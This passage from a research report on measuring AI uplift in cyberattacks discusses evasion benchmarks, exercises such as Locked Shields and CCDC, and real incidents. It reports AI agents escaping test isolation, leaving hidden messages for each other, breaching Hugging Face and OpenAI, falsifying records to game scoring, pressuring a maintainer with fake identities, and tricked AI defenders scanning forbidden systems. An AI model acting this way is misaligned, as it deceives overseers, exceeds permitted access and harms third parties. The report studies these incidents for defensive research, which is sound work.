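| FrontierCyber (226 challenges) | 15% | 38% |
| CyScenarioBench (multi-stage attacks) | 27% | 59% |
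| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

The newer model was considerably better at attacking but about the same at evasion. This suggests that stealth doesn't automatically improve with other hacking skills. If so, newer models may raise undefended uplift faster than defended uplift.

The evidence for this is weak, however, because there are so few tasks. The Atomic suite has 22 in total, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once. It averaged 100% in the other two groups, so the two it never solved must have been Evasion tasks. Its 52% average on Evasion could mean that it solves each of the remaining Evasion tasks about half the time, or that it always solves some tasks and never solves others. In the second case, the score would stay at about 52% until a model solved one of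 the difficult tasks, so gradual improvement wouldn't show.

A score on isolated tasks is also hard to convert into the chance of completing an intrusion unnoticed. If an attacker had to evade detection at five points, with an independent 52% chance of success at each, they would get past all five about 4% of the time. But the outcomes are unlikely to be independent, since an attacker whose method works once may use it again. One failure also might not end the attack, because defenders may not read an alert for hours.

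An Evasion task presumably also gives a model a clear reason to avoid detection. In a whole intrusion, the model has to infer that stealth matters and decide how much progress to give up for it. A model could therefore do well on the isolated tasks and still be easy to detect when it isn't told to be stealthy. A model with a poor score could still succeed if it finishes before anyone responds.

Decoys are another way to measure detectability, and they raise few false alarms. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports research by Horizon3 in which 21 AI models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. Some models fell for them more than 90% of the time. Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, thinks the models' training on public security data leads them to open decoys such as fake login details.

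If this holds more generally, decoys would reduce the measured uplift for people who let an AI agent do the work. They might have less effect on people who use a chatbot but choose for themselves which files to open. Horizon3's figures compare models with people, whereas an uplift trial would need to compare people with and without AI. Horizon3 also has a commercial interest in the subject, since Antani promotes decoys as the cheapest and most effective way to catch AI hackers.

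The newest models' success in the Zero Energy results doesn't by itself show how detectable they were. Counting the endpoint protection's alerts in each run would help, but only for models acting alone, because AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, according to Help Net Security.

### Scoring detection fairly in a human trial

Even without a live defender, a trial can compare how noisy participants with and without AI are, if it keeps good recordings. The organisers would record network traffic, activity on each machine and the participants' commands. After the last participant has finished, they would run one fixed set of detection rules over all the recordings, as the Tularosa Study did when it replayed its traffic through Suricata.

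If the organisers run the detection rules at the end of the trial, they can improve the rules during it without distorting the comparison between groups. Beltz and colleagues, who expanded their Suricata rules between rounds of the GAMBiT experiments, could in principle run the new rules over the earlier round's recorded traffic. The organisers can also try a second rule set to check whether the AI group still looks noisier or quieter than the control group.

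A commercial product is harder to keep fixed because its maker may change it at any time. Organisers who want one for realism could use it alongside the fixed rules. They would also have to decide whether to let it block attackers. Blocking can end the attack early and so reduce the alert count, so a product that only records gives a more accurate measure of noise. However, Prinos and Brush point out that Defender's automatic response is fully on by default, so switching it off may not match how companies use it.

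Analysts would then review the recordings without knowing which participants had AI. An analyst who knows, and who expects AI to be noisy, may interpret a doubtful alert as an attack. A connection to a chatbot could also reveal a participant's group, so the organisers should provide the AI on a separate computer or remove its traffic from the recordings. They can test whether this worked by asking the analysts to guess each participant's group. If the analysts are right much more than half the time, something revealed the groups, possibly the participants' speed. The organisers can't disguise speed without removing part of the effect they want to measure.

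Several other details affect whether the scores are fair:

- Some recordings should contain no attack. Otherwise, an analyst who calls everything an intrusion would have a perfect detection rate.
- Analysts should see the alerts in order and at the original speed, and say when they would have declared an intrusion. If they can look ahead, they will recognise early alerts too easily. Unfortunately, this makes the review take as long as the attack.
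- Each analyst should see recordings from both groups in random order, because they will learn the usual route through the network after watching a few attacks.
- Two analysts should review at least some of the same recordings independently, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the person.
- For reconstruction, the organisers should compare the analysts' account with the participants' commands, and count steps that the analysts invented as well as steps that they missed.

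Participants also need a reason to avoid detection, or those who know how to do so will look less skilled in the recordings than they are. The organisers should tell both groups, in the same words, that analysts will review the recordings and that being noticeable will count against them. Paying people for each alert they avoid would reward doing nothing, so the organisers should instead pay for steps completed before the analysts recognised the intrusion.

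Like the warning in the Tularosa study, this may change how people attack and may help one group more than the other. Experienced people can act on the warning themselves, while novices may pass it on to the AI, which may not attack more quietly as a result. The attacking agent in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* produced thousands of alerts despite instructions to work patiently.

The recordings also allow a rough estimate of defended uplift. The organisers would add an assumed containment time to the time at which the analysts recognised the intrusion, and count an attack as successful only if the participant finished before then. This estimate uses each participant's own speed and noise, so it doesn't assume that skilled and unskilled attackers are equally likely to be stopped. It still assumes that a defender would not have slowed the attacker before containing them, and that the attacker would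 not have changed course in response.

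## Purple-team and live-fire exercises as trial formats

A trial needs defenders on the network during the attack to show how an attacker reacts to being interrupted, because recordings can't show this. Security exercises have worked this way for years, so organisers could adapt one instead of designing a defended trial from scratch. But exercises are designed to train people, test a company or find a winner, and all the usual formats would need changes to measure uplift.

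| Format | What the defenders know | What counts | What the white team controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open purple-team session | Each attack step, before it happens | Whether the tools recorded, flagged or blocked the step | The list of steps and the pace |
| Blind red-team test | Nothing, because only a few managers know about the test | Whether the attackers reach an agreed goal, and how fast the SOC detects and contains them | The permitted targets and an emergency stop |
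| Live-fire exercise | That attacks are coming, but not which or when | Resisting attacks, keeping services running, reporting incidents | The network, the scenario, the timetable and the scoring |
| Collegiate contest | The same as in a live-fire exercise | Service uptime and business tasks, minus points for intrusions | The same, plus which attackers face which team |

### Open purple-team sessions

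In an open purple-team session, the attacker announces a step, such as copying a password from a server's memory, and carries it out. The defenders check whether their tools detected it. If they find a record but no alert, they write a new rule, and the attacker repeats the step to see whether the rule works. Then both sides move on to the next step.

Defenders in a purple-team session can ask the attacker which alerts the attack caused, which produces an unusually exact record of what the tools detect. By contrast, Prinos and Brush struggled to work out which of Defender's alerts NodeZero had caused.

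The session has a serious flaw as an experiment, though, because the defence improves during it. Suppose the rules catch 4 of 10 steps in the morning and 8 of 10 by the afternoon. If the attackers without AI go in the morning and those with AI go in the afternoon, AI will appear to double the share of steps detected, even if both groups do the same things. The organisers could freeze the rules until everyone has finished, but the defenders would then lose the main benefit of taking part.

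Announcing each step also makes time to detection meaningless. If the attackers work from a fixed list, they don't choose their own route, which is something an AI might help them do. A purple-team session is therefore more useful before a trial, to check that the sensors work, or after it, to find out what the defenders missed.

### Blind tests of a working SOC

In a blind test, a few managers agree with the red team on a goal, such as reaching the payroll database, and list the systems that are off limits. They don't tell the SOC. The red team attacks over days or weeks while the analysts deal with their usual alerts. If the analysts notice the attack, they respond as they would to a real one, and the managers have to decide when to tell them it is a test, ideally before anyone contacts the police. Afterwards, the two sides compare their timelines.

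Unannounced tests measure ordinary vigilance better than any other format, because even secretive exercises give the defenders some warning. EIN Presswire's *Maryland Guard and Estonian partners defend critical infrastructure in dynamic cyber exercise* (2026) describes a military exercise in May in which the organisers spread the attackers over several off-site locations and neither side knew the other's plans. But the defenders knew they were in Tallinn to stop an attack that week.

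Blind tests are hard to repeat. A SOC that has just caught one red team will be more suspicious when the next one arrives. If the company waits several months, its staff, software and network may all have changed. Proper random assignment would probably need dozens of companies willing to let outsiders break into their networks.

AI agents would make some companies less willing to allow live-fire exercises on their real networks. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacking agent attacked the simulation platform itself when defenders blocked it. On a real network, the equivalent target might be the company's cloud provider.

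Blind tests could still help readers interpret a trial on a practice network. If a company's SOC takes three days to notice a blind red team and the trial's defenders take 20 minutes to notice a similar attack, the trial's result may not apply to that company.

### Locked Shields and Cyber Coalition

In a live-fire exercise, a red team attacks in real time while the defenders, called blue teams, try to keep a simulated organisation or country running. The best known is Locked Shields, which the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre in Tallinn, has run since 2010. *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025) divides the blue teams' work into four stages, in which they harden their systems before the attacks start, detect and stop attacks, report what they saw, and restore damaged systems. Each team defends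 more than 140 machines over two days.

The 2026 exercise pitted 16 blue teams against an expected 8,000 attacks, or about 500 per team, according to am.ee's *Algas maailma suurim kübermäng Locked Shields, kus kaalul on riikide ellujäämine* (2026). This volume puts defenders under a different pressure from a normal week in a SOC, where the difficulty is noticing one intrusion among thousands of harmless events. A noisier attacker might make little difference to defenders already facing 500 attacks. Dijk and colleagues also caution that real attacks are more subtle than those in exercises.

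The final scores are hard to use as evidence about what works. Tammsoo (2026), in *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats*, interviewed blue-team members from the 2024 exercise and compared their answers with the official scores. The successful teams used automation effectively and coordinated well. But nobody assigned automation to teams at random, so the best-prepared teams may have automated more and also scored higher for other reasons.

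Tammsoo also cites Mäses, who argues that exercises often reward scoring points more than the behaviour that makes a defence succeed, and Maennel, who found that post-exercise reviews often rely on subjective interpretation. Locked Shields avoids this subjectivity when scoring automated attacks by using event logs to determine whether an exploit worked, and a trial could copy that method directly.

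Locked Shields has been a testing ground for AI defenders more than a source of results about them. Dijk and colleagues propose that language models turn users' support tickets into commands, fix bad settings and write incident reports, but they don't measure how well a model does these tasks in the exercise. They complain that an annual event is too rare for reproducible testing, and want an environment that runs several times a year without human red-teamers. This would suit researchers who build defensive software, but an uplift trial needs human attackers because it measures their performance.

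Their more immediate contribution is recordings from the 2024 Partners' Run, the rehearsal before the main event. The recordings cover 31.6 hours of network traffic, with labels that separate the red team's activity from everything else. Suricata raised many false alarms on this traffic, including when no attack was under way. Trial organisers could use the recordings to test their detection rules before recruiting anyone.

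Mauno Pihelgas, a co-author of the paper, took part in the March 2026 Partners' Run with a team trying out defensive AI agents. He describes several agents that each found the same vulnerability on a different machine at slightly different times, and he thinks they would have been quicker if they had shared what they knew. The observation is useful, but it isn't backed by scores or a comparison team. am.ee reports that both attackers and defenders had AI tools by the main event, so the 2026 results can't serve as a baseline without AI.

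Cyber Coalition, another NATO exercise, is hard to use as a baseline, although a lead planner told The Irish Times (2026), "we don't use AI within the exercise". About 1,800 people took part over seven days, and a NATO red team attacked. One of Ireland's two teams lost its simulated power grid for perhaps 10 or 15 minutes, and the other kept it running throughout. Each country adapted the scenario to its own infrastructure and chose which threats to practise against, so a difference between two countries' outages could come from the scenario. A difference between Cyber Coalition and an exercise with AI could have many causes besides AI.

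### Claude as a defender in student contests

The Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC) is closer to an experiment, because the student teams defend copies of the same network. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026) describes the western regional from the red team's side. A black team builds the network, the red team attacks all the student teams, an orange team sends the students business tasks, and gold and white teams handle scoring and logistics.

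Anthropic has entered its Claude models as a blue team since 2025:

| Contest | Claude's place | How its conditions differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western qualifier, February 2025 | 10th of 28 | The red team attacked it less aggressively than the human teams |
| Western regional, March 2025 | 6th of 9 | It didn't have to defend devices such as security cameras |
| Western regional, March 2026 | 5th of 9 | 30–40 agents, with no camera, thermal printer or industrial control panel |
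| National final, April 2026 | 7th of 11 | Up to 32 agents, against student teams of eight |

The 2025 results come from Anthropic, which is open about Claude's advantages. Claude also had a handicap in the qualifier, where Anthropic's researchers accidentally gave it an outdated tool for running commands. Because the advantages helped Claude and the outdated tool hurt it, nobody can say whether 10th place was too high or too low. *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, gives the placing at the national final but not the number of attacks each team stopped.

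A team's ranking also depends on work other than defence. Qweary reports that at the 2026 regional, Claude's team kept fewer services running than most student teams and lost more points to the red team. Qweary believes that Claude's team also answered more business tasks than all the other teams combined, although the orange team judged over half of its answers to be nonsensical, made up or incomplete. A team could therefore finish in the middle of the table despite a poor defence, and a trial that scored attackers by the blue team's total points would give them credit when that team did badly on business tasks.

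The attacks were unequal in other ways too. The red team leader at the regional could raise or lower the pressure on particular teams. At the national final, two to four red-teamers attacked each blue team (Qweary, 2026, *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals*). Two veterans using Claude Code attacked the AI team, while their colleagues attacked the students. The AI team finished seventh, but it might have finished fifth or ninth against a different pair.

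Some of Claude's failures would be odd in a human defender. In the 2025 regional, it could never use one server because logging in played a text animation of an aquarium, which filled the model's working memory. Each new copy of Claude then forgot that it had been trying to log in. In 2026, the red team sent the AI defenders a message suggesting that some of their own files were malicious. The defenders then began shutting down their own services, though the message may not have been the only cause, since another attacker had just taken down their router. They also scanned the red team's systems, which the rules forbade. Organisers who want AI defenders to stand in for a SOC would have to stop attackers from talking to them, or accept that the trial partly measures how well attackers can trick the AI.

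### AI on the attacking side

AI has become common among the attackers in these contests. The northeastern organisers listed Claude as "Red Team MVP" in NECCDC's *Regionals Debrief* (2026). The Star reports that at the national final, one red-teamer's AI agents noticed newly installed software, found its default password and broke in while he was buying lunch. Another red-teamer's agent installed malware on his own laptop. These stories suggest that AI makes attackers faster but also makes strange mistakes, though they can't show whether the speed or the mistakes matter more.

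The closest thing to an uplift comparison took place at the 2026 western regional. Qweary had built Swarnam, a tool that coordinates several Claude agents for attacks, and four of the eight student volunteers on the red team used it. Qweary calls the difference between operators with and without the tool "immense" and says everyone who used or watched it agreed.

It is a promising arrangement with nearly every problem that a trial is supposed to prevent:

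- Qweary doesn't say how the students came to use the tool or not, and doesn't report separate results for the two groups.
- Qweary passed access to teammates and helped them to finish attacks, so people without the tool benefited from it.
- Trouble with the logging system cost the AI users time on the first day, and some students fell back on their personal accounts.
- The gold team lead told the red team to stop submitting findings after the first day unless they were new or important, which could have hidden any later difference.
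- The student blue teams had Claude as well, with $100 of usage each.

Qweary's one personal comparison is between more than 30 findings on the first day with Swarnam and 5 to 10 per event before it. However, this network had nearly twice as many scored services as earlier events in the season, so there was more to find, and Qweary had gained several months of practice. Swarnam may well have helped a lot, but Qweary built it and so is not the best judge of how much.

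NATO has also brought AI into Crossed Swords, a CCDCOE exercise that trains attackers as well as defenders. DVIDS's *Maryland National Guard participates in Crossed Swords 25 with Estonian partners* (2026) describes AI-driven tools in the 2025 exercise, which had 240 participants. An American officer said that the exercise let his unit "measurably improve", but the article contains no measurements. The 2026 exercise ran from 2 to 6 November with more than 250 participants (Teige, 2026, *AI Enters NATO’s Cyber Drill*). The organisers brought AI agents and OpenAI's Daybreak into the offensive training (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*). NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help in an exercise that month (Tucker, 2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*). These announcements show that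 military organisers are willing to give attackers AI, but they are not evidence of uplift.

Whether defenders can tell AI attackers from human ones matters for trials that keep defenders unaware of who has AI. In the Russian exercise Standoff in October, security teams from Russian companies spent eight hours reconstructing attacks, some by human hackers and some by AI agents. One prize went to the team that was best at telling the two apart. The organiser, the security company Positive Technologies, gave this account to CNews' *ИИ в атаке и защите* ("AI in attack and defence").

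If defenders can do this reliably, they may treat AI-assisted attackers differently in a trial. But the article doesn't give the winners' accuracy, and the best of several teams could have won by guessing. People who use AI may also be harder to recognise than agents working alone. Positive Technologies also used the occasion to promote its AI investigator, MaxPatrol O2.

### A blind comparison in Singapore

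A large exercise can include a controlled comparison without being disrupted. In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran one during Singapore's Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise in 2025 to test whether attacks planned by an AI system were as effective for training defenders as attacks planned by people. Six blue teams each faced three scenarios over three days. Two were human-written and the same for every team, and the third was one of two AI-generated scenarios. The defenders didn't know which scenarios were AI-generated.

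The researchers gave out a questionnaire the next day, during a purple-team session, and analysed answers from 75 people. The defenders rated the AI-generated scenarios almost the same as the human ones for learning, engagement, believability and challenge. The difference on each was less than 0.05 standard deviations, and the researchers could rule out one as large as half a standard deviation.

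The attacks may still have differed in how hard they were to stop, since the AI-generated ones took over 3 or 4 machines and the human-written ones took over 11 and 28. Tung and colleagues measured how the defenders experienced the training, not how quickly they detected attacks. The study's design is a useful precedent for an uplift trial because every team faced both kinds of attack without knowing which was which.

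They also report that experts took up to 30 person-months to write two attack paths for the exercise, and that their system cuts such work to days. If that holds elsewhere, organisers could more easily produce several networks with workable routes through them, so that defenders don't see the same route twice.

### Turning an exercise into a trial

Suppose a contest has six blue teams and recruits 24 pairs of attackers. The organisers give the pairs a skills test and sort them into six sets of four pairs with similar scores. Within each set, they randomly choose two pairs to use AI, and randomly send one pair with AI and one without to a defended network and the other two to an undefended copy.

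Each blue team faces the two defended pairs from one set, on different days. A second draw decides which blue teams face AI first:

| | Day 1, network A | Day 2, network B |
|---|---|---|
| Three blue teams | Attackers with AI | Attackers without AI |
| The other three blue teams | Attackers without AI | Attackers with AI |
| Six undefended copies | Three pairs with AI, three without | Three pairs with AI, three without |

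The blue teams will probably defend better on the second day, but this affects attackers with and without AI equally often. Every team faces AI once, which keeps the contest fair to the students. The teams need a new network on the second day because they would already know the weak points of the old one.

This arrangement could still mislead if defenders learned more from a day against AI-assisted attackers than from a day against unaided ones. The organisers can check by looking only at the first day, when every blue team was fresh. With 12 blue teams, they could avoid the problem by using fresh defenders for every attack. Either way, they would need many more attackers, because with six pairs in each group, one success changes the success rate by 17 percentage points.

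The AI group should have working accounts and some practice before the contest starts, so that login problems don't affect the results. The other group should use supplied computers that can't reach a chatbot. Pairs must not share passwords or access with other pairs, which red-teamers will find unnatural because they normally help their colleagues.

Every blue team gets the same written brief. It might allow 30 minutes to prepare, let defenders isolate any laptop at once and require them to ask before taking a server offline. The white team should answer these requests after a fixed delay, say ten minutes, because replying faster to one team would change that team's time to containment. The brief should say that some attackers may have AI, without saying which. After each attack, the organisers can ask the defenders to guess whether the attacker had AI.

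Between the two days, the white team restores the detection rules to the same saved version and clears old alerts. The AI defenders' notes from the first day also have to be erased, including any summaries they wrote for themselves. Human defenders will remember the first day, so the order of the attacks has to be balanced.

All machines should use one clock, and the organisers should record every attacker's commands and AI conversations, along with the alerts, the defenders' actions and the state of each service. They should store these records where participants can't reach them. At the western regional, a red-teamer got hold of the blue teams' conversations with Claude for the whole competition.

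The organisers also have to replace the contest's points with a result they choose in advance, such as whether the attackers copied the customer records before the defenders contained the attack. The students can still have a scoreboard, as long as attackers don't earn points for spectacular damage, because red-teamers with two days to impress an audience already have little reason to avoid detection.

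A purple-team session can follow the last attack. The attackers go through what they did, the defenders say what they noticed, and both check their memories against the logs. The students would have more fun if it were held after the first day, but they would then start the second day knowing what they had missed.

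## What real intrusions show about detection and response

Unlike defenders in an exercise, who know that attacks are coming, defenders in a real intrusion have to notice the attack among their usual alerts. Several organisations have published accounts of how this went when an AI did much of the hacking.

In some of these cases, people chose the targets and used AI to attack them, as participants in an uplift trial do. In the others, AI agents attacked real organisations during tests that went wrong, without anyone telling them to. These accidents produced much more detailed records of the defenders, but they can't show what AI adds to a person's hacking.

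### People who used AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

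The human operators picked the targets, approved each move from reconnaissance to attack, and decided what data to take. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Taking data from a database required another two to six hours of Claude's time and 5 to 20 minutes of the operator's. At that pace, a security operations center would have to respond on the same day.

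The defender in this case was Anthropic, the AI's supplier, which detected the operation in mid-September 2025 from sustained activity on its own service. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It doesn't report what any victim's SOC noticed or did, or whether the group returned with new accounts or another company's model. It also gives no start date for the operation, so readers can't work out the time to detection. There was evidence that the group had already passed its access to other teams, and banning Claude accounts would not have removed those teams from the victims' networks.

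A supplier that looks for misuse can stop only attackers who use its AI, whereas a SOC can stop attackers with or without AI, so the two affect uplift differently. In the invented example of a fast AI, the uplift against a 2-hour defender was 53 points, and it would fall to about 24 if the supplier also stopped half of the AI users in time. A trial that gives participants unmonitored accounts leaves out this defence, even if its SOC is excellent.

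GTG-1002 was probably noisy. Claude sent several requests per second at its busiest and relied mostly on common open-source tools, which detection rules presumably cover. It also claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Any failed logins would have given defenders more to notice. This is an inference, since Anthropic could not see the victims' alerts.

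A smaller operation offers similar evidence on speed of response. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach*, an online wiki page, reports that one person used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. The security company Gambit Security disclosed the campaign in February 2026 after recovering the attacker's materials. Seven weeks is a long time to operate under close monitoring, though the attacker may have spent only a few days on each target.

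### Hugging Face's weekend

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The company meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents looking for a way to cheat discovered that they could leave each other messages on Artifactory, a server that supplied their software packages. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

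The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July. OpenAI says in its August technical report that they went from there to administrative access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

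Several of Hugging Face's monitoring systems produced signals during the attack, noze reports, but the company didn't connect them or raise their priority in time. An AI system that sorts alerts eventually connected them, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

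The staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) says shutting down the vulnerable component interrupted the agents' progress. However, the number of recorded actions had already nearly halved, from 7,677 on Saturday to 3,892 on Sunday. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on Sunday for reasons they couldn't determine, so some of the decline may have had nothing to do with Hugging Face. A human attacker could have restarted the agents.

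The agents adapted to fixed obstacles. When Hugging Face's systems blocked direct outgoing traffic, the agents sent it through a public service instead. There is no comparable record of how they reacted to the people who removed them.

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack in unusual detail, with a timeline covering about 17,600 actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline at length. Hugging Face could recover so many actions because it had retrieved logs from an outside machine that the agents used as a base. Most victims never see the attacker's own logs. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and Hugging Face found the rest after working out how the agents had encoded their data.

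Even with all this, the defenders seem to have misjudged the agents' goal. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Trials that score analysts on how well they reconstruct an attack should probably test whether they can identify the machines and accounts the attacker controlled, not the attacker's goal.

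The disclosure also reports that the commercial models Hugging Face first tried refused to analyse the attack, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company's staff switched to an open model on their own machines and did in hours what they say would usually take days. A trial that removes safeguards from the attackers' models but not the defenders' would handicap the defenders.

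### OpenAI's own network

The agents also broke into OpenAI's research systems, where a different security team had two chances to stop them.

On 26 June, agents took administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about port scanning. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents overloaded the server and it went down. Responders found the unauthorised account and other changes that revealed the takeover only after the outage, and they took the server offline on 5 July.

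The first responders found the source within a day. They presumably let the activity continue because it came from an approved test. Better detection tools would not have helped with that decision.

OpenAI blocked the vulnerable routes, withdrew the shared password and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents set up a new message board by writing messages in folder names instead of files. By 9 July they had reached the internet through a different flaw in Artifactory. This is the clearest case in these reports of attackers getting round a defender's response. But OpenAI had launched new agents, some of them trained while the earlier message board was in use, so the case doesn't quite show one attacker adapting.

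On 19 July, agents running a different model found a stolen signing key and code that other agents had left from the earlier break-in, and used them to make themselves administrators again. An alert about unusual account activity that day finally led to a full response. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages.

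OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face about some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. This helped both companies realise that they were investigating the same intruders.

### Other tests that reached real targets

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a test of seven models on two cyber ranges in July. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

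In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The agent changed its behaviour in response to a person acting against it, which could not have happened on AISI's ranges because nobody was watching them.

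AISI's security team first learned of this on the morning of 28 July, when its monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

The hour is impressive, but AISI owned the computers the attackers were running on and could switch them off, which a company under attack from outside can't do. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed for the test could have flagged it sooner.

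In a simpler accident, the security company Irregular told models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The exercise's fictional target also happened to share its name with a real domain. OpenAI (2026) explains in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that one of its models broke into the real website through a basic flaw, apparently believing that the site was part of the exercise. OpenAI mentions no reaction from the site's owners during the attack, so the model may have been unable to distinguish the site from a passive target.

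On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed further breaches, in which its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest breach could have gone unnoticed for three months or more, although Anthropic may have found it some time before disclosing it.

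### How slow the defenders were

The organisations count their response times from different starting points, so the times in the table run from the attacker's first known action against each defender, using the dates above. Hugging Face's time to detection assumes that staff recognised the attack on Monday 13 July, because the disclosure of Thursday 16 July dates detection only to "earlier this week".

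| Defender | First action | Time to detection | Time to containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, against GTG-1002 | Not published | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI, first takeover of Artifactory | 26 June | 1 day to find the source, 9 days to recognise a takeover | 9 days |
| OpenAI, renewed activity | 8 July | 11 days | About 12 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | About 2 days | About 2 days |
| AISI | 25 July | Up to 3 days | Up to 3 days |

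In the example of a fast AI, uplift is about 14 points if the defender takes an average of 2 days to contain an intrusion, about 7 points if it takes 9 days, and 5 points if there is no defender. If these times were typical, a trial with a passive target would estimate uplift fairly well, as it would for a defender as slow as Equifax.

Publicly reported intrusions are probably not typical. A security operations center that removes an intruder within an hour has little to write about, so the public record leaves out many of the quickest responses. It also leaves out the attacks that nobody noticed.

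### What the cases reveal about attackers' reactions

Real intrusions clearly show two of the things that trials with passive targets leave out. Attackers at OpenAI came back after a defender removed them, and those on GitHub changed their behaviour when someone challenged them.

The evidence is mixed on whether failed attempts have consequences for attackers. The use of Tor ended every run in AISI's test, but the agents at Hugging Face failed repeatedly and nobody removed them for two days. Anzenna's *the agent was cheating on a test* points out that failed attempts had no consequences for those agents, while each one took up some of the defenders' attention. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face's own conclusion that AI agents can test more routes, replace failed ones faster and leave defenders with more evidence to interpret. This suggests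 that a trial's defenders should have to investigate failed attempts themselves, and that organisers shouldn't assume that every failure leads to a response.

It is harder to tell whether time pressure affected the agents. They gained control of Hugging Face's servers before anyone stopped them, but there is no sign that they hurried because they expected a defender. It is an assumption that their documented speed would help against a quicker defender.

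The agents did try to hide their actions, but mostly from the benchmark rather than from network defenders. They wrongly believed that the benchmark would check how they had solved each task, so they researched ways to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An agent that expected a SOC to be watching might put the same effort into deceiving it, but this behavior doesn't show whether the deception would succeed.

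None of the reports describes a decoy catching an intruder, and none could include a count of the people who decided not to attack. For GTG-1002, the case closest to an uplift trial, we can only presume what effects the victims' defenders had.

### Why case reports can't measure uplift

The attacks that defenders discover differ from those they miss. Suppose 50 of 100 AI-assisted intrusions are noisy and 50 are quiet, and defenders discover 80% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones. They would discover 45 intrusions, 40 of them noisy, so AI-assisted attackers would appear much noisier than they are.

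Victims also have to recognise that an attacker used AI. Hugging Face could tell from the huge number of automated actions, but it didn't know which model was behind them. An attacker who asks a chatbot for advice on a separate laptop would leave no such sign. The attackers who most resemble the participants in RAND's trial are therefore the most likely to be missing from the record, or to appear in it as ordinary hackers. Anthropic can see what people ask Claude, but not what they ask other companies' models or models they run themselves.

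Organisations then choose which cases to describe. Malpedia's catalogue entry *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) links to a September 2026 Anthropic report on misuse and tags that report with 37 labels of the kind Anthropic gives to groups it tracks. Anthropic gave GTG-1002 its own report, presumably because the case was unusual.

These cases also have no control group, so even an exact count of GTG-1002's successful intrusions wouldn't show how many the same people would have managed without Claude. The victims differ too. Hugging Face, for example, runs servers that process files uploaded by strangers, which gave the agents a way in that doesn't exist at many companies.

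The organisations that write these reports have reasons to present themselves well. Anthropic, which sells AI, uses the GTG-1002 case to recommend it for defence. Hugging Face emphasises that AI detected the intrusion, although it admits in its later timeline that it failed to connect the signals during the attack. OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have caught its agents. But all of them published embarrassing details, and the Hugging Face and OpenAI accounts support each other where they describe the same stolen credentials.

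In their independent review, Wijk and colleagues did not check the detection and containment times that would be most useful to someone designing a trial, because OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted roughly $400,000 of free model usage for their experiments, and OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information. They also relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

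## Cost, variance and the choice of trial design

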